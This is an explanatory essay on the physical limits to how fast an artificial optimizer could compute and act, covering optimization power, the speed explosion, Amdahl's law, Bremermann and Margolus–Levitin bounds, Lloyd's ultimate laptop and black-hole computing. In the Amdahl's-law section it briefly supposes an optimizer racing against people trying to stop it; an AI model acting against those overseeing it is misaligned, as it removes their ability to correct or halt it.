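# Physical limits on how fast an artificial optimizer can compute and act

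## What does speed mean for an optimizer, and what can limit it?

An optimizer is a system that chooses among possible actions or designs to reach outcomes that rank high by some goal. A chess program is an optimizer, and so is an engineer designing a bridge. The word suits artificial intelligence (AI) because it leaves open whether the system thinks anything like a human. Physics limits how fast any optimizer can work. A given amount of matter can perform only so many logical steps per second, computing produces heat, and signals take time to cross a machine. Outside the machine, it takes time to transport materials, construct buildings and run experiments, and a faster computer does not by itself speed up any of these.

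In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". How quickly it would unfold, and how quickly the resulting machines could change anything outside a computer, depends on which physical limits are reached first. One view is that the limits on computing are too far above present machines to matter. Another is that slow physical processes would limit the pace however fast the machine could think.

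### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on how much an optimizer achieves. Rank all the possible outcomes by the goal. Count the ones at least as good as the outcome that the optimizer reached, and divide by the total number. Optimization power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

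If exactly one setting of ten on/off switches opens a door, a person who sets them at random succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. An optimizer that finds that setting has reached the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes, so its optimization power is 10 bits. If 32 of the settings opened the door, the same success would be a 1 in 32 outcome and count for only 5 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that count as success. A one-in-a-trillion outcome corresponds to about 40 bits.

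The number depends on how probable each outcome would be without the optimizer. Counting settings works for the switches because each is equally likely under random flipping, but most real outcomes are not equally likely, so the measure needs these probabilities as a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such measures, makes this baseline an explicit assumption. Yudkowsky himself conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the great majority of real problems. The measure is most useful as a standard for thinking clearly about what an optimizer does.

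The definition does not include time. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores how many trials the optimizer needed and how many of them had to happen one after another. Richard Kennaway, commenting under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), asked whether the right unit would be bits per second, but noted that this rate would rise in proportion to clock speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster does not make it intelligent. It therefore seems best to use bits to describe how good a result is, and a separate set of quantities to describe how long the optimizer takes to get it.

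### Four measures of speed

Throughput is the number of operations per second, summed over all the parts of a system that work in parallel. An operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit. Serial speed is the number of steps a system can complete per second when each step depends on the one before. Latency is the delay between sending a signal or request and receiving its effect. Cycle time is the time for one round of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result.

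A bakery shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a factory makes 6,000 loaves an hour, and each loaf takes three hours because the dough has to rise before it can bake. Someone baking at home makes one loaf in the same three hours. The factory's throughput is 18,000 times higher, but its serial speed is the same. A shop that orders bread at six in the evening and receives it at six the next morning experiences a latency of twelve hours, which a bigger factory would not shorten. If the baker wants a better recipe, she has to mix, bake, taste and adjust, which gives a cycle time of a little over three hours and about seven rounds in a day. Baking hundreds of variants side by side would help, but she would still have to wait for one batch to come out of the oven before she could use what she learned from it in the next.

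A machine can have a million times the brain's serial speed and still have lower throughput. Good, in a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, supposed that computers would reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain. He still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the limits on very large computers, noted that the brain's elements are slow and inefficient but together make a very powerful computing system.

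### The speed explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished an "intelligence explosion", a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, from a "speed explosion", a sequence of ever faster ones. Writers on Good's argument had often conflated the two. The argument for a speed explosion starts from the observation that computer speed has doubled at regular intervals, say every two years. If human-level AI systems take over processor design, and each doubling still requires two years of their working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time the speed would have passed every finite value.

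Chalmers traced this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is somewhat different. In that model, a fixed budget can buy more artificial researchers as computing becomes cheaper. This increases throughput but does not necessarily make any single researcher think faster.

Chalmers argued that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. Machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or more intelligent without becoming faster, although he thought the two explosions would work especially well together. He accepted that neither could continue forever, because relativity and quantum mechanics forbid endless doubling. Even in a universe without either, a finite supply of energy would prevent it. But he found it unlikely that human thought runs anywhere near the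 physical maximum, so both speed and intelligence could still go far beyond the human level. This is a good argument that machines could surpass us, but it does not settle how much a system could get done in the outside world as it became faster and more intelligent.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) defined a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources and asked who would notice one. His main example is a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts keep the same pace relative to everything they interact with. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would appear to slow down. If computing speed doubled at ever shorter intervals, the outside world would appear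 to come to a stop.

Hutter also considered using the extra computing power to add more minds. No individual would then think faster, but the larger society may well produce more inventions per year. In a third case, the closest to an AI system acting in the real world, the mind speeds up but its environment does not. The mind can think longer about each observation, but it receives less new information per hour of its own thinking. Hutter expected its decisions to improve, though he cautioned that there may be a limit to what any amount of thought can extract from limited information. He compared the situation to working with colleagues who answer very slowly. If they sped up, a person would get more done, and the change would feel the same as if that person had slowed down.

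To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a one-second wait for a reply would seem to last eleven and a half days, and a year of construction would seem to last a million years. Sandberg observed that faster processing also makes communication delays between distant parts of a large computer appear longer.

### Three kinds of limit

Sandberg expected a civilization's information processing to grow until it met "the limits set by physical law and technology". He left limits on a system's ability to interact with the surrounding physical world out of his review, though he called them obviously important. This suggests sorting the limits into three kinds.

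Physical law limits every possible machine, and these limits are the only ones that no future invention can be expected to remove. No signal travels faster than light, and a given amount of energy supports only a certain rate of change.

Some limits apply only to a particular way of building a machine. Sandberg discussed a proposed mechanical computer that works by sliding tiny rods. Its signals cannot travel faster than sound moves through the material it is built from, which is about 17 kilometres per second in diamond. If an engineer uses electrical or optical signals instead, the limit becomes the speed of light, roughly 300,000 kilometres per second. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* treats hardware supply, another technology-specific limit, as a significant bottleneck for a self-improving AI, because somebody has to manufacture new computing power and plug it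 in before any system can use it.

The last kind of limit is the time that processes in the world take. Wheat takes months to ripen, a cargo ship takes weeks to cross an ocean, and concrete has to harden before it can carry a load. The line between this kind and the previous one is not sharp, because better tools shorten some of these durations (an aeroplane crosses the same ocean in hours). But the rate of each process doesn't depend on how fast the optimizer computes. Planning the voyage on a computer a thousand times faster would not make the ship sail any faster.

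Sorting the limits in this way helps prevent the common mistake of drawing conclusions about speed from the mere existence of a limit. One reader of the forum post replied that it had shown fairly convincingly that limits exist, but had given no strong reason why the rise of a self-improving AI should take longer than one second, though the reader did expect it to take longer. Estimating the speed requires the value of each limit and the share of the whole process that it governs. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a summary of Yudkowsky's later work on self-improving AI, lists among its topics whether, and how much, the tools for sensing and manipulating the world would be a bottleneck for faster thinkers.

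### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering can be used to calculate how much a bottleneck limits speed. The computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967) argued that engineers could not keep increasing speed by joining more processors together. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs managed data and had to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share on a machine built for one purpose, but were highly unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that managing data would by itself limit throughput to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors worked on the rest.

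Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries his name takes only a few lines to derive. Let a job take one unit of time. Let p be the share of the work that some improvement can speed up, and let s be the factor by which it does so. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The improved part now takes p/s, so the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

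total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). Amdahl's own estimate follows from this limit. If 20% of the work has to run in sequence, the maximum speed-up is 1/0.2, or 5, and if a little over 13% does, it is about 7.5.

The law applies equally to projects and processors. If a ten-year project has nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, perhaps for a crop to grow or a test to finish, then p is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the thinking gets faster.

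| Thinking runs faster by | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | Whole project | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 9 years | 1 year | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 | 11 months | 1 year | 1.9 years | 5.3 |
| 100 | 33 days | 1 year | 1.09 years | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | under 5 minutes | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |
| without limit | none | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |

If a project takes nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster. Thinking a hundred times faster already achieves nearly all of that gain. At that point, doubling the thinking speed again would save 16 days, whereas halving the wait would save six months. Hutter's fast mind would experience the project almost entirely as waiting.

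John Gustafson, who worked on parallel computers at Sandia National Laboratories, thought engineers drew too pessimistic a conclusion from Amdahl's formula. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three physics simulations run on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, for which the formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson's group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. The formula gives lower figures because it assumes a job of constant size. People who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, which mostly increases the parallel part of the work.

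Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. If the project still takes ten years and the thinking runs a hundred times faster, the planners can put nine hundred years' worth of thought into it, which could make the result far better. But the one-year wait would still take a year, and getting its result sooner may matter more to an optimizer racing against rivals or people trying to stop it.

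The formula makes two further assumptions that matter for an advanced AI. It assumes that thinking and waiting happen one after the other, although some thinking can usually be done during the wait. It also holds p constant, but a sufficiently good thinker might find a different plan that reaches the same goal with a month of waiting instead of a year. With near-instant thinking, the ten-year project would then take a month, a speed-up of about 120. Faster thinking alone could not achieve this under the old plan. Much of the disagreement over how fast an AI could act in the world is about how often such plans exist and whether an optimizer can find them by thought alone.

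## How many operations can a kilogram of matter perform in a second?

The best-known answer is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, for a kilogram of matter converted entirely into radiation at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. For a kilogram of ordinary atoms, a rough estimate is 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Both figures are based on quantum mechanics, which links a system's energy to how fast it can change.

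### Bremermann's conjecture

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram it weighs, including its power supply. By processing a bit he meant sending it along any channel inside the system, such as the connection between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit.

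A computer has to represent each bit physically, for example by a hole in a paper tape. Bremermann considered a machine that represents bits with energy levels. Suppose it has a total energy E and can tell two levels apart only if they differ by at least ΔE. A single component that uses the whole range has about E/ΔE distinguishable levels. If that number is 1,000, the component stores only about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if the machine divides the same energy among 1,000 components, each of which holds either ΔE or nothing, it can store 1,000 bits. The most it can store is therefore about E/ΔE bits.

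Two formulas from physics turn this into a speed. Einstein's E = mc² gives the most energy that a machine of mass m can contain. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as Bremermann read it, says that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time Δt of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In a time Δt, the machine can therefore distinguish levels no closer together than h/Δt, and it can read at most EΔt/h bits. Dividing by Δt gives

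maximum rate = mc²/h bits per second

Later writers usually give Bremermann's limit for one kilogram as 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. His own figure is slightly higher because he rounded generously. He expected real machines to fall short of the limit, since part of their mass has to serve as measuring apparatus and some measurements give the wrong answer. He called the result a conjecture because he knew his argument did not cover every complication. He used it mainly to show that some searches are too large for any computer.

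The computer scientist W. W. Bledsoe saw that the conjecture would also limit serial speed. A memory must be large enough to hold its bits, but light takes longer to cross a larger one. By balancing these constraints, Bledsoe found that fetching information from memory takes at least 10⁻²⁰ seconds in any computer no denser than 20 grams per cubic centimetre, which is slightly denser than gold. A machine that must finish each fetch before starting the next could then complete at most 10²⁰ steps per second, though one that makes many fetches in parallel could have a much higher throughput.

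The weak point of the derivation is its use of the uncertainty principle. Lloyd reported in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that critics had accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the principle. The physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown that an accurate energy measurement does not have to take long. Correctly interpreted, the principle limits how fast a system can change. A system whose energy is uncertain by ΔE needs a time of at least h/4ΔE to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the original one. Bremermann's number is roughly right, but it needs a different argument.

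### The Margolus–Levitin bound

In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin asked how many distinct states an isolated system can pass through in a second. In quantum mechanics, two states are fully distinct, or orthogonal, if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 moves to an orthogonal state.

The proof is short. Any quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies. Let pₙ be the probability that a measurement would find the energy Eₙ, and count energies from the lowest one, so that E₀ = 0. Each component behaves like the hand of a clock that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, it has turned through the angle Eₙt/ħ, where ħ is h/2π. The overlap between the state at time t and the state at the start is the average of all these hands, treated as arrows and weighted by their probabilities:

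S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

At the start, all the arrows point in the same direction and the overlap is 1. When they cancel, the overlap is 0 and the system has reached an orthogonal state.

The real part of the overlap is Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ). Margolus and Levitin applied an inequality that holds for every x from zero upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Put x = Eₙt/ħ, multiply by pₙ and add up all the terms. The probabilities sum to 1, and the terms in x sum to Et/ħ, where E is the average energy. The sine terms sum to minus the imaginary part of S. The result is

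Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S

When the system reaches an orthogonal state, both the real and the imaginary part of S are zero. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, and therefore

t ≥ πħ/2E = h/4E

A superposition with an equal chance of having energy 0 or 2E has average energy E and achieves this minimum. The phase of the zero-energy part stays fixed, while the phase of the other part makes half a turn in exactly h/4E. The two parts' contributions to the overlap with the original state then cancel, so the new state is fully distinguishable from the original.

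The older bound, which the Soviet physicists Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm published in 1945, has the same form but uses the spread in energy instead of the average: t ≥ h/4ΔE, where ΔE is the standard deviation. Either bound can be the stricter one, depending on the system. If a system has a tiny chance of an enormous energy, its average can be low while its spread is huge. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound would then permit an almost instant change, which the Margolus–Levitin bound rules out. A system whose energy has almost no spread hardly changes, however large its average energy, and only the Mandelstam–Tamm bound reflects this.

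Both bounds apply to every system, so the minimum time is the longer of the two. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that this combined bound is tight, so no stricter bound can depend only on the average and spread of the energy. If the two bounds are equal, the state with two energies reaches the minimum exactly. If they differ, no state reaches it, but some come arbitrarily close.

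*Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the Margolus–Levitin minimum time. It follows that a system with some probability of being in each of its possible states, such as any object in equilibrium with warm surroundings, can never reach it.

The independent researcher Bryan Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, a preprint from August, asked how quickly the average value of a measurable quantity can change. He derived the bound

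Et ≥ 0.1725 ħ (Δ/σ)²

where Δ is the change and σ is half the range of values the quantity can take. A change half as large needs only a quarter of the energy or a quarter of the time. For a change across the full range, Nasr's more exact formula approaches h/4, the same as for a complete flip. This seems to suggest that a computer could save energy by changing its bits only slightly. But a slight change is harder to read, and detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many repetitions, which would cancel most of the saving.

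### Why long computations run at half the rate

A system that flips every h/4E seconds makes 4E/h flips per second, but it only moves back and forth between two states. A useful computation normally has to pass through a long series of different states. Margolus and Levitin showed that this takes up to twice as long per step.

Suppose a system runs through N mutually orthogonal states at a steady pace and returns to the start after a time T. Every clock hand must then be back where it began, so it must have made a whole number of turns. The possible energies are therefore 0, h/T, 2h/T and so on. To produce N different orthogonal states, the system needs at least N of these energies, and the cheapest choice is to use the lowest N with equal probability. Their average is E = (N − 1)h/2T. Each step takes T/N, so the time per step is at least

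t = ((N − 1)/N) × h/2E

The minimum average time per step is h/4E for a sequence of two states and 0.45 h/E for ten, and it approaches h/2E for very long sequences. Longer sequences require the system to include more high energies, which raise the average. At the h/2E limit, adding one joule of energy to a computer can raise its speed by at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second. Margolus and Levitin also showed that ordinary large objects have enough energy levels to approach this rate in principle.

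Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, gives the Margolus–Levitin bound as h/2E, twice the minimum time of h/4E that the theorem sets for a single change of state. The difference probably arises because h/2E is the correct figure for each step in a long sequence. Published ceilings for one kilogram similarly differ because they use different definitions of a step.

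| What counts as one step | Steps per second | For one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one bit, in the 1962 argument | E/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Moving to the next state in a long sequence | 2E/h | 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Flipping one bit back and forth | 4E/h | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

A factor of four matters little here. It is much more important whether a machine could ever use all of its mc² for computing.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

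Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated how fast a computer could run if it used all its mass-energy to compute. His "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Lloyd counted each bit flip as an operation, so he used the rate 4E/h and obtained 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

This total does not depend on how the machine divides up its work. If N logic gates, the components that carry out operations, share the energy E equally, each gate has E/N and performs 4E/(hN) operations per second, so together they perform 4E/h. With one joule, a single gate could perform 6 × 10³³ operations per second, while a million gates could perform 6 × 10²⁷ each. An engineer can therefore trade serial speed for parallelism. A job whose steps all depend on one another would run best on a few gates with a lot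 of energy each.

The machine's memory capacity depends on its entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in. A system with 2ᵐ possible states can store m bits. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter in a litre has the most possible states as hot radiation, at about 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin, when it could store roughly 2 × 10³¹ bits. He compared this state to a thermonuclear explosion and noted that packaging alone would make the limit hard to reach.

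At full speed, each bit would flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre machine, and each bit would flip nearly ten billion times in that interval. The parts would have to work almost independently, so a computation that needed constant communication between them would run far more slowly.

Errors create an even more serious problem, because a computer that corrects them has to expel the information about them, which releases heat. Lloyd assumed that the laptop would do this by radiating from its surface at the temperature of its memory, and found that it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's power output. The laptop would use up the energy equivalent of its entire mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd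 concluded that such a computer would have to run well below the maximum speed. (The wattage matches a cube radiating from all six sides, with a total area of 0.06 square metres. Lloyd gives the surface area as 0.01 square metres, which is the area of one side.)

Physicists can already produce matter at very high energies by colliding heavy nuclei in particle accelerators. Lloyd treated a collision between two such nuclei as a computation and estimated that it performs about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits in 10⁻²⁵ seconds, or roughly one operation per bit before the pieces fly apart. His figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second assumes complete control over matter in an even less familiar state, which he acknowledged nobody has. It therefore seems best to treat the number as an upper limit that doesn't imply anyone could build a machine close to it.

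### Computing with ordinary atoms

If the computer has to remain solid, most of its mc² cannot make it compute faster. The E in the Margolus–Levitin bound is the energy above the lowest state the system can reach. No process that engineers could use for computing turns the protons and neutrons in ordinary matter into radiation, so nearly all the energy in a kilogram of matter lies below that state.

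Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, about fifty billion times fewer than the ultimate laptop. The kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, each of which could in principle store one bit. The electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons could flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times per second.

The difference comes from the energy used. Under the bound, flipping a bit 10¹⁵ times per second requires an energy of at least h × 10¹⁵/4, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) gives almost the same figure, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, for the typical energy of a strong chemical bond in a living cell. Flipping 10²⁵ bits at this rate requires at least 1.7 million joules, or about 400 kilocalories, while the ultimate laptop uses 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Giving each atom more energy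 could speed it up, but much more would break the bonds that hold the material together.

Small quantum systems run at the speed limit for the energy they use. Some experimental quantum computers store bits in the spins of atomic nuclei and flip them with a magnetic field. Each flip takes exactly h/4E, where E is the energy of the interaction between the spin and the field. Reilly and Lloyd say that some steps in photosynthesis can reach the limit too. Ordinary electronic computers are much slower than the limit because each logic gate moves millions of electrons to process one bit.

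The figure of 10⁴⁰ is an order-of-magnitude estimate that leaves out practical problems such as getting data in and out. Lloyd calculated that if a machine with 10²³ bits could transfer 10¹² bits per second, reading and rewriting its whole memory would take thousands of years. A useful machine would need a very large number of parallel connections. But the estimate assumes a material that could exist on a desk, so it is a more sensible ceiling for an AI system than 5 × 10⁵⁰.

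### Black-hole computers

Most of the delay inside the ultimate laptop comes from its size. Compressing it would let signals cross it sooner, so more of its operations could depend on one another. At the extreme, a kilogram compressed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, far smaller than a proton. Lloyd calculated that it could still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, because the mass is the same, but it would hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

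With so few bits to share the energy, each one would flip in about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds, roughly the time light would take to travel around the hole. Any bit could therefore influence any other during a single operation, and the whole machine would work as one serial computer. It would perform over 10³⁴ serial steps per second, compared with about 10¹⁹ for the laptop in its one-litre form.

In theory, a programmer would encode the input in the matter that forms a black hole. The output would come from Hawking radiation, which physicists expect black holes to emit as they evaporate. This assumes that the information comes back out, which physicists would need a complete theory of quantum gravity to confirm. A one-kilogram black hole would last only about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for at most 10³² operations.

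Reilly and Lloyd argue that programming a black hole may be impossible in practice. The number of operations a black hole performs over its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, but the number of bits it can hold grows only with the square. If errors occur at a steady rate, the information about them soon exceeds what the hole can store. A one-kilogram hole could tolerate roughly one error in 10¹⁶ operations, and a larger hole would have to be even more reliable. Reading the answer could also be difficult, because a black hole scrambles information so thoroughly that unscrambling it may require an enormous computation.

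A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass, so waiting for a larger one to evaporate soon becomes impractical. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would take about 2 × 10⁶⁷ years, and its radiation would look completely random for roughly the first half of that time. Black holes therefore show what extreme serial speed would involve, but they give little reason to expect that anyone could achieve it.

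### Must every operation produce a distinct state?

The ceilings based on the Margolus–Levitin bound assume that every operation moves the computer to an orthogonal state, as flipping a bit does. But Jordan, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found a way for a quantum computer to carry out any number of operations while passing through only about three orthogonal states.

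For a computation of G logic gates applied one after another, Jordan used an older design by Richard Feynman and Alexei Kitaev that adds a counter to the computer. Whenever the counter moves from one number to the next, the machine applies the corresponding gate. The counter behaves like a particle sliding along a line of numbered positions. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be spread over many positions at once, like a wave. Jordan made the wave about G positions wide.

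A wave that wide would cover gates that the computer has not yet applied. To avoid this, Jordan added G idle steps before the real computation and another G after it. The wave starts on the first idle steps, where the computer still holds its input, moves across the G real gates, and stops on the last idle steps, where every part of the wave carries the answer.

A wave becomes fully distinguishable from its original state only once it has moved by about its own width. Here this happens twice in the whole computation, however large G is. A wide, smooth wave also has very little energy. In Jordan's basic version, the number of gates per second falls as 1/G, but the energy falls as 1/G². The ratio of gates per second to energy therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit.

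Such a low energy makes the timing of each gate uncertain, but Jordan argues that the gates stay in order because their timings are perfectly correlated. For example, the computer always applies the seventh gate before the eighth, though nobody can say exactly when. The wave also spreads out as it travels, so Jordan worked through an example with longer idle stretches, in which a measurement at the end would find the completed computation with a probability of at least 88%.

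The Margolus–Levitin theorem is still correct. It limits how many distinguishable states a system can pass through per second, and the counterexample shows that this is not the same as the number of logical operations the system can perform. So no figure based on energy alone, including 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, is a proven limit on computing speed.

This does not show that a computer could run infinitely fast. If the forces between its parts have a fixed strength, Jordan's machine does not speed up as G grows, and its only advantage is that it needs less energy. To keep getting faster on the same energy, it would need forces that grow stronger as the computation gets longer. Jordan left open whether some other design could avoid this. He also knew of no proof that a computation at such low energy could survive noise and imperfect components, a serious gap because real machines have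 both.

He proposed two further assumptions that would restore a ceiling. If there is a maximum number of bits per unit of volume, ρ, then neighbouring bits are at least about ρ^(−1/3) apart. If no signal travels faster than v, an operation on two neighbours takes at least

t ≈ ρ^(−1/3)/v

In a kilogram of ordinary matter with 10²⁵ bits in one litre, the bits are about half a nanometre apart, a distance light crosses in 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. If every bit is always interacting with one of its neighbours, and each operation takes that long, the total is about 3 × 10⁴² operations per second. Abandoning the energy argument raises the estimate for ordinary matter by a factor of a few hundred, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

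The same reasoning is less reliable for matter at extreme densities. Gravity is thought to limit the information in any region to about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface. This limit may not be usable as the maximum density because, as Jordan cautioned, it may no longer be clear under those conditions what it means for two bits to be near each other.

### Can time dilation speed up a computer?

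Relativity seems to offer another way around the limits. If two people separate and meet again, the one who accelerated has aged less. A person could leave a computer running, go on a fast journey and return after it has done centuries of work. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, asked how large this time advantage could be, defining it as the computer's running time divided by the time that passes for the observer.

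Suppose the observer accelerates steadily at the strength of Earth's gravity for ten years, while the computer coasts to the same meeting point. Their formula gives an advantage of about 17, so the computer would have run for roughly 170 years. A stronger acceleration would give much more. But quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer experiences empty space as warm, which physicists call the Unruh effect, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, then after a time t of the observer's own

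ln(time advantage) ≤ πkTt/ħ

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

This rules out an infinite advantage in a finite time but permits an enormous finite one. At room temperature, the right-hand side grows by about 10¹⁴ every second. To get near the bound, the observer would have to accelerate at around 7 × 10²² metres per second squared, which no known vehicle or material could survive. Engineering would limit the acceleration long before the Unruh effect mattered.

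Borsten and Kim mainly wanted to exclude stranger possibilities, in which a computer runs forever and an observer sees the result after a finite wait. General relativity on its own appears to allow this in certain curved spacetimes. In one of them, anti-de Sitter space, the computer could travel outwards for an infinite time by its own clock while the observer waits only a finite time. But the computer would be slightly warm throughout the trip, and over an infinite time it would almost certainly meet a particle with enough energy to destroy it.

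In another scheme, the observer dives into a rotating black hole while the computer stays outside and sends its results in after them. In the idealized theory, the observer receives signals from the computer's entire infinite future before crossing an inner boundary. But real black holes evaporate, and if a bath of radiation kept the hole from shrinking, the radiation would eventually destroy the computer. A single dive could still give a very large advantage, but the observer would probably burn up at the inner boundary and could not repeat it. This part of the argument depends on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity, so it is weaker than the result for an accelerating observer in ordinary space.

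The analysis covers only observers with a physical body. Borsten and Kim note that an observer made purely of information could travel as a signal at the speed of light and experience no time. An AI system might do this, but it could get the same effect with fewer resources by pausing itself until the computer had finished. In either case, the answer would seem to the system to arrive at once, though the computation would take just as long for everyone else, including any rivals.

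## How much can an optimizer find by searching faster?

A faster optimizer can try more possibilities, but many ordinary problems have more possibilities than any computer could try. Bremermann stated his limit to show this. Half of his 1962 paper is about optimization, particularly how evolution finds good combinations of genes when it has had time to try so few of them.

### Problems too large for any computer

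Suppose a problem has n variables that can each be 0 or 1, and a formula gives every combination a score. An exhaustive search scores all 2ⁿ combinations and keeps the best. With 30 variables there are about a billion combinations, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Bremermann calculated from his limit that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process at most about 10⁹³ bits. Problems that require more than this are called "transcomputational".

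Bremermann considered 300 variables out of reach, which is slightly too strong if each combination takes only one bit of processing. The Earth-sized computer would then finish in about fifty million years, and problems would go out of reach at 309 variables. If the computer has to process all 300 bits of every combination, it would need about sixteen billion years, so his conclusion seems reasonable. Many real problems are far larger. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 cells has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Bremermann put the number of human genes at 10,000 or more, and if each came in only two versions, there would be at least 10³⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

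Evolution therefore cannot have found working genomes by trying combinations at random. It must have used some pattern among the combinations that work, and Bremermann thought programmers would have to do the same. He wrote that faster machines would help, but that people would have to look "for refinements, for tricks, for every ingenuity that we can think of".

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), applied the limit to the control of complex systems. Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the system has states that require different ones. Ashby's rounded version of the limit was "Everything material stops at 10¹⁰⁰" (quoted in Fischer, 2018, *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*).

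Ashby concluded from Bremermann's limit in 1966 that nobody can study an arbitrary relation whose "cylindrance" is above 270, according to ashby.info's *Bremermann's limit*, which summarizes his notebooks. Cylindrance is the number of variables that someone has to consider together because the relation does not break down into relations among fewer. A relation among thousands of variables may be manageable if it breaks down into relations among two or three at a time. Ashby published *Some Consequences of Bremermann's Limit for Information Processing Systems* in 1968, and Conant reprinted it in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981).

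A huge number of possibilities rules out only the methods that have to examine them all. Some of Ashby's successors took Ashby's argument further than this. The cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville argued that a teacher cannot strictly control a class, because 30 pupils with a billion possible brain states each give the class 10²⁷⁰ possible states, far more than any computer could process. Fischer agreed that teachers should not seek strict control, but he rejected the calculation as a reason. People who learn or design something do not work through every possible state, and chess players consider only a few of the moves available to them.

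### How many bits does blind search provide?

Blind search means trying outcomes at random and keeping the best. After N trials, the fraction of all outcomes at least as good as the best one found is on average 1/(N + 1). Converting this fraction to bits gives

optimization power from N blind trials ≈ log₂ N bits

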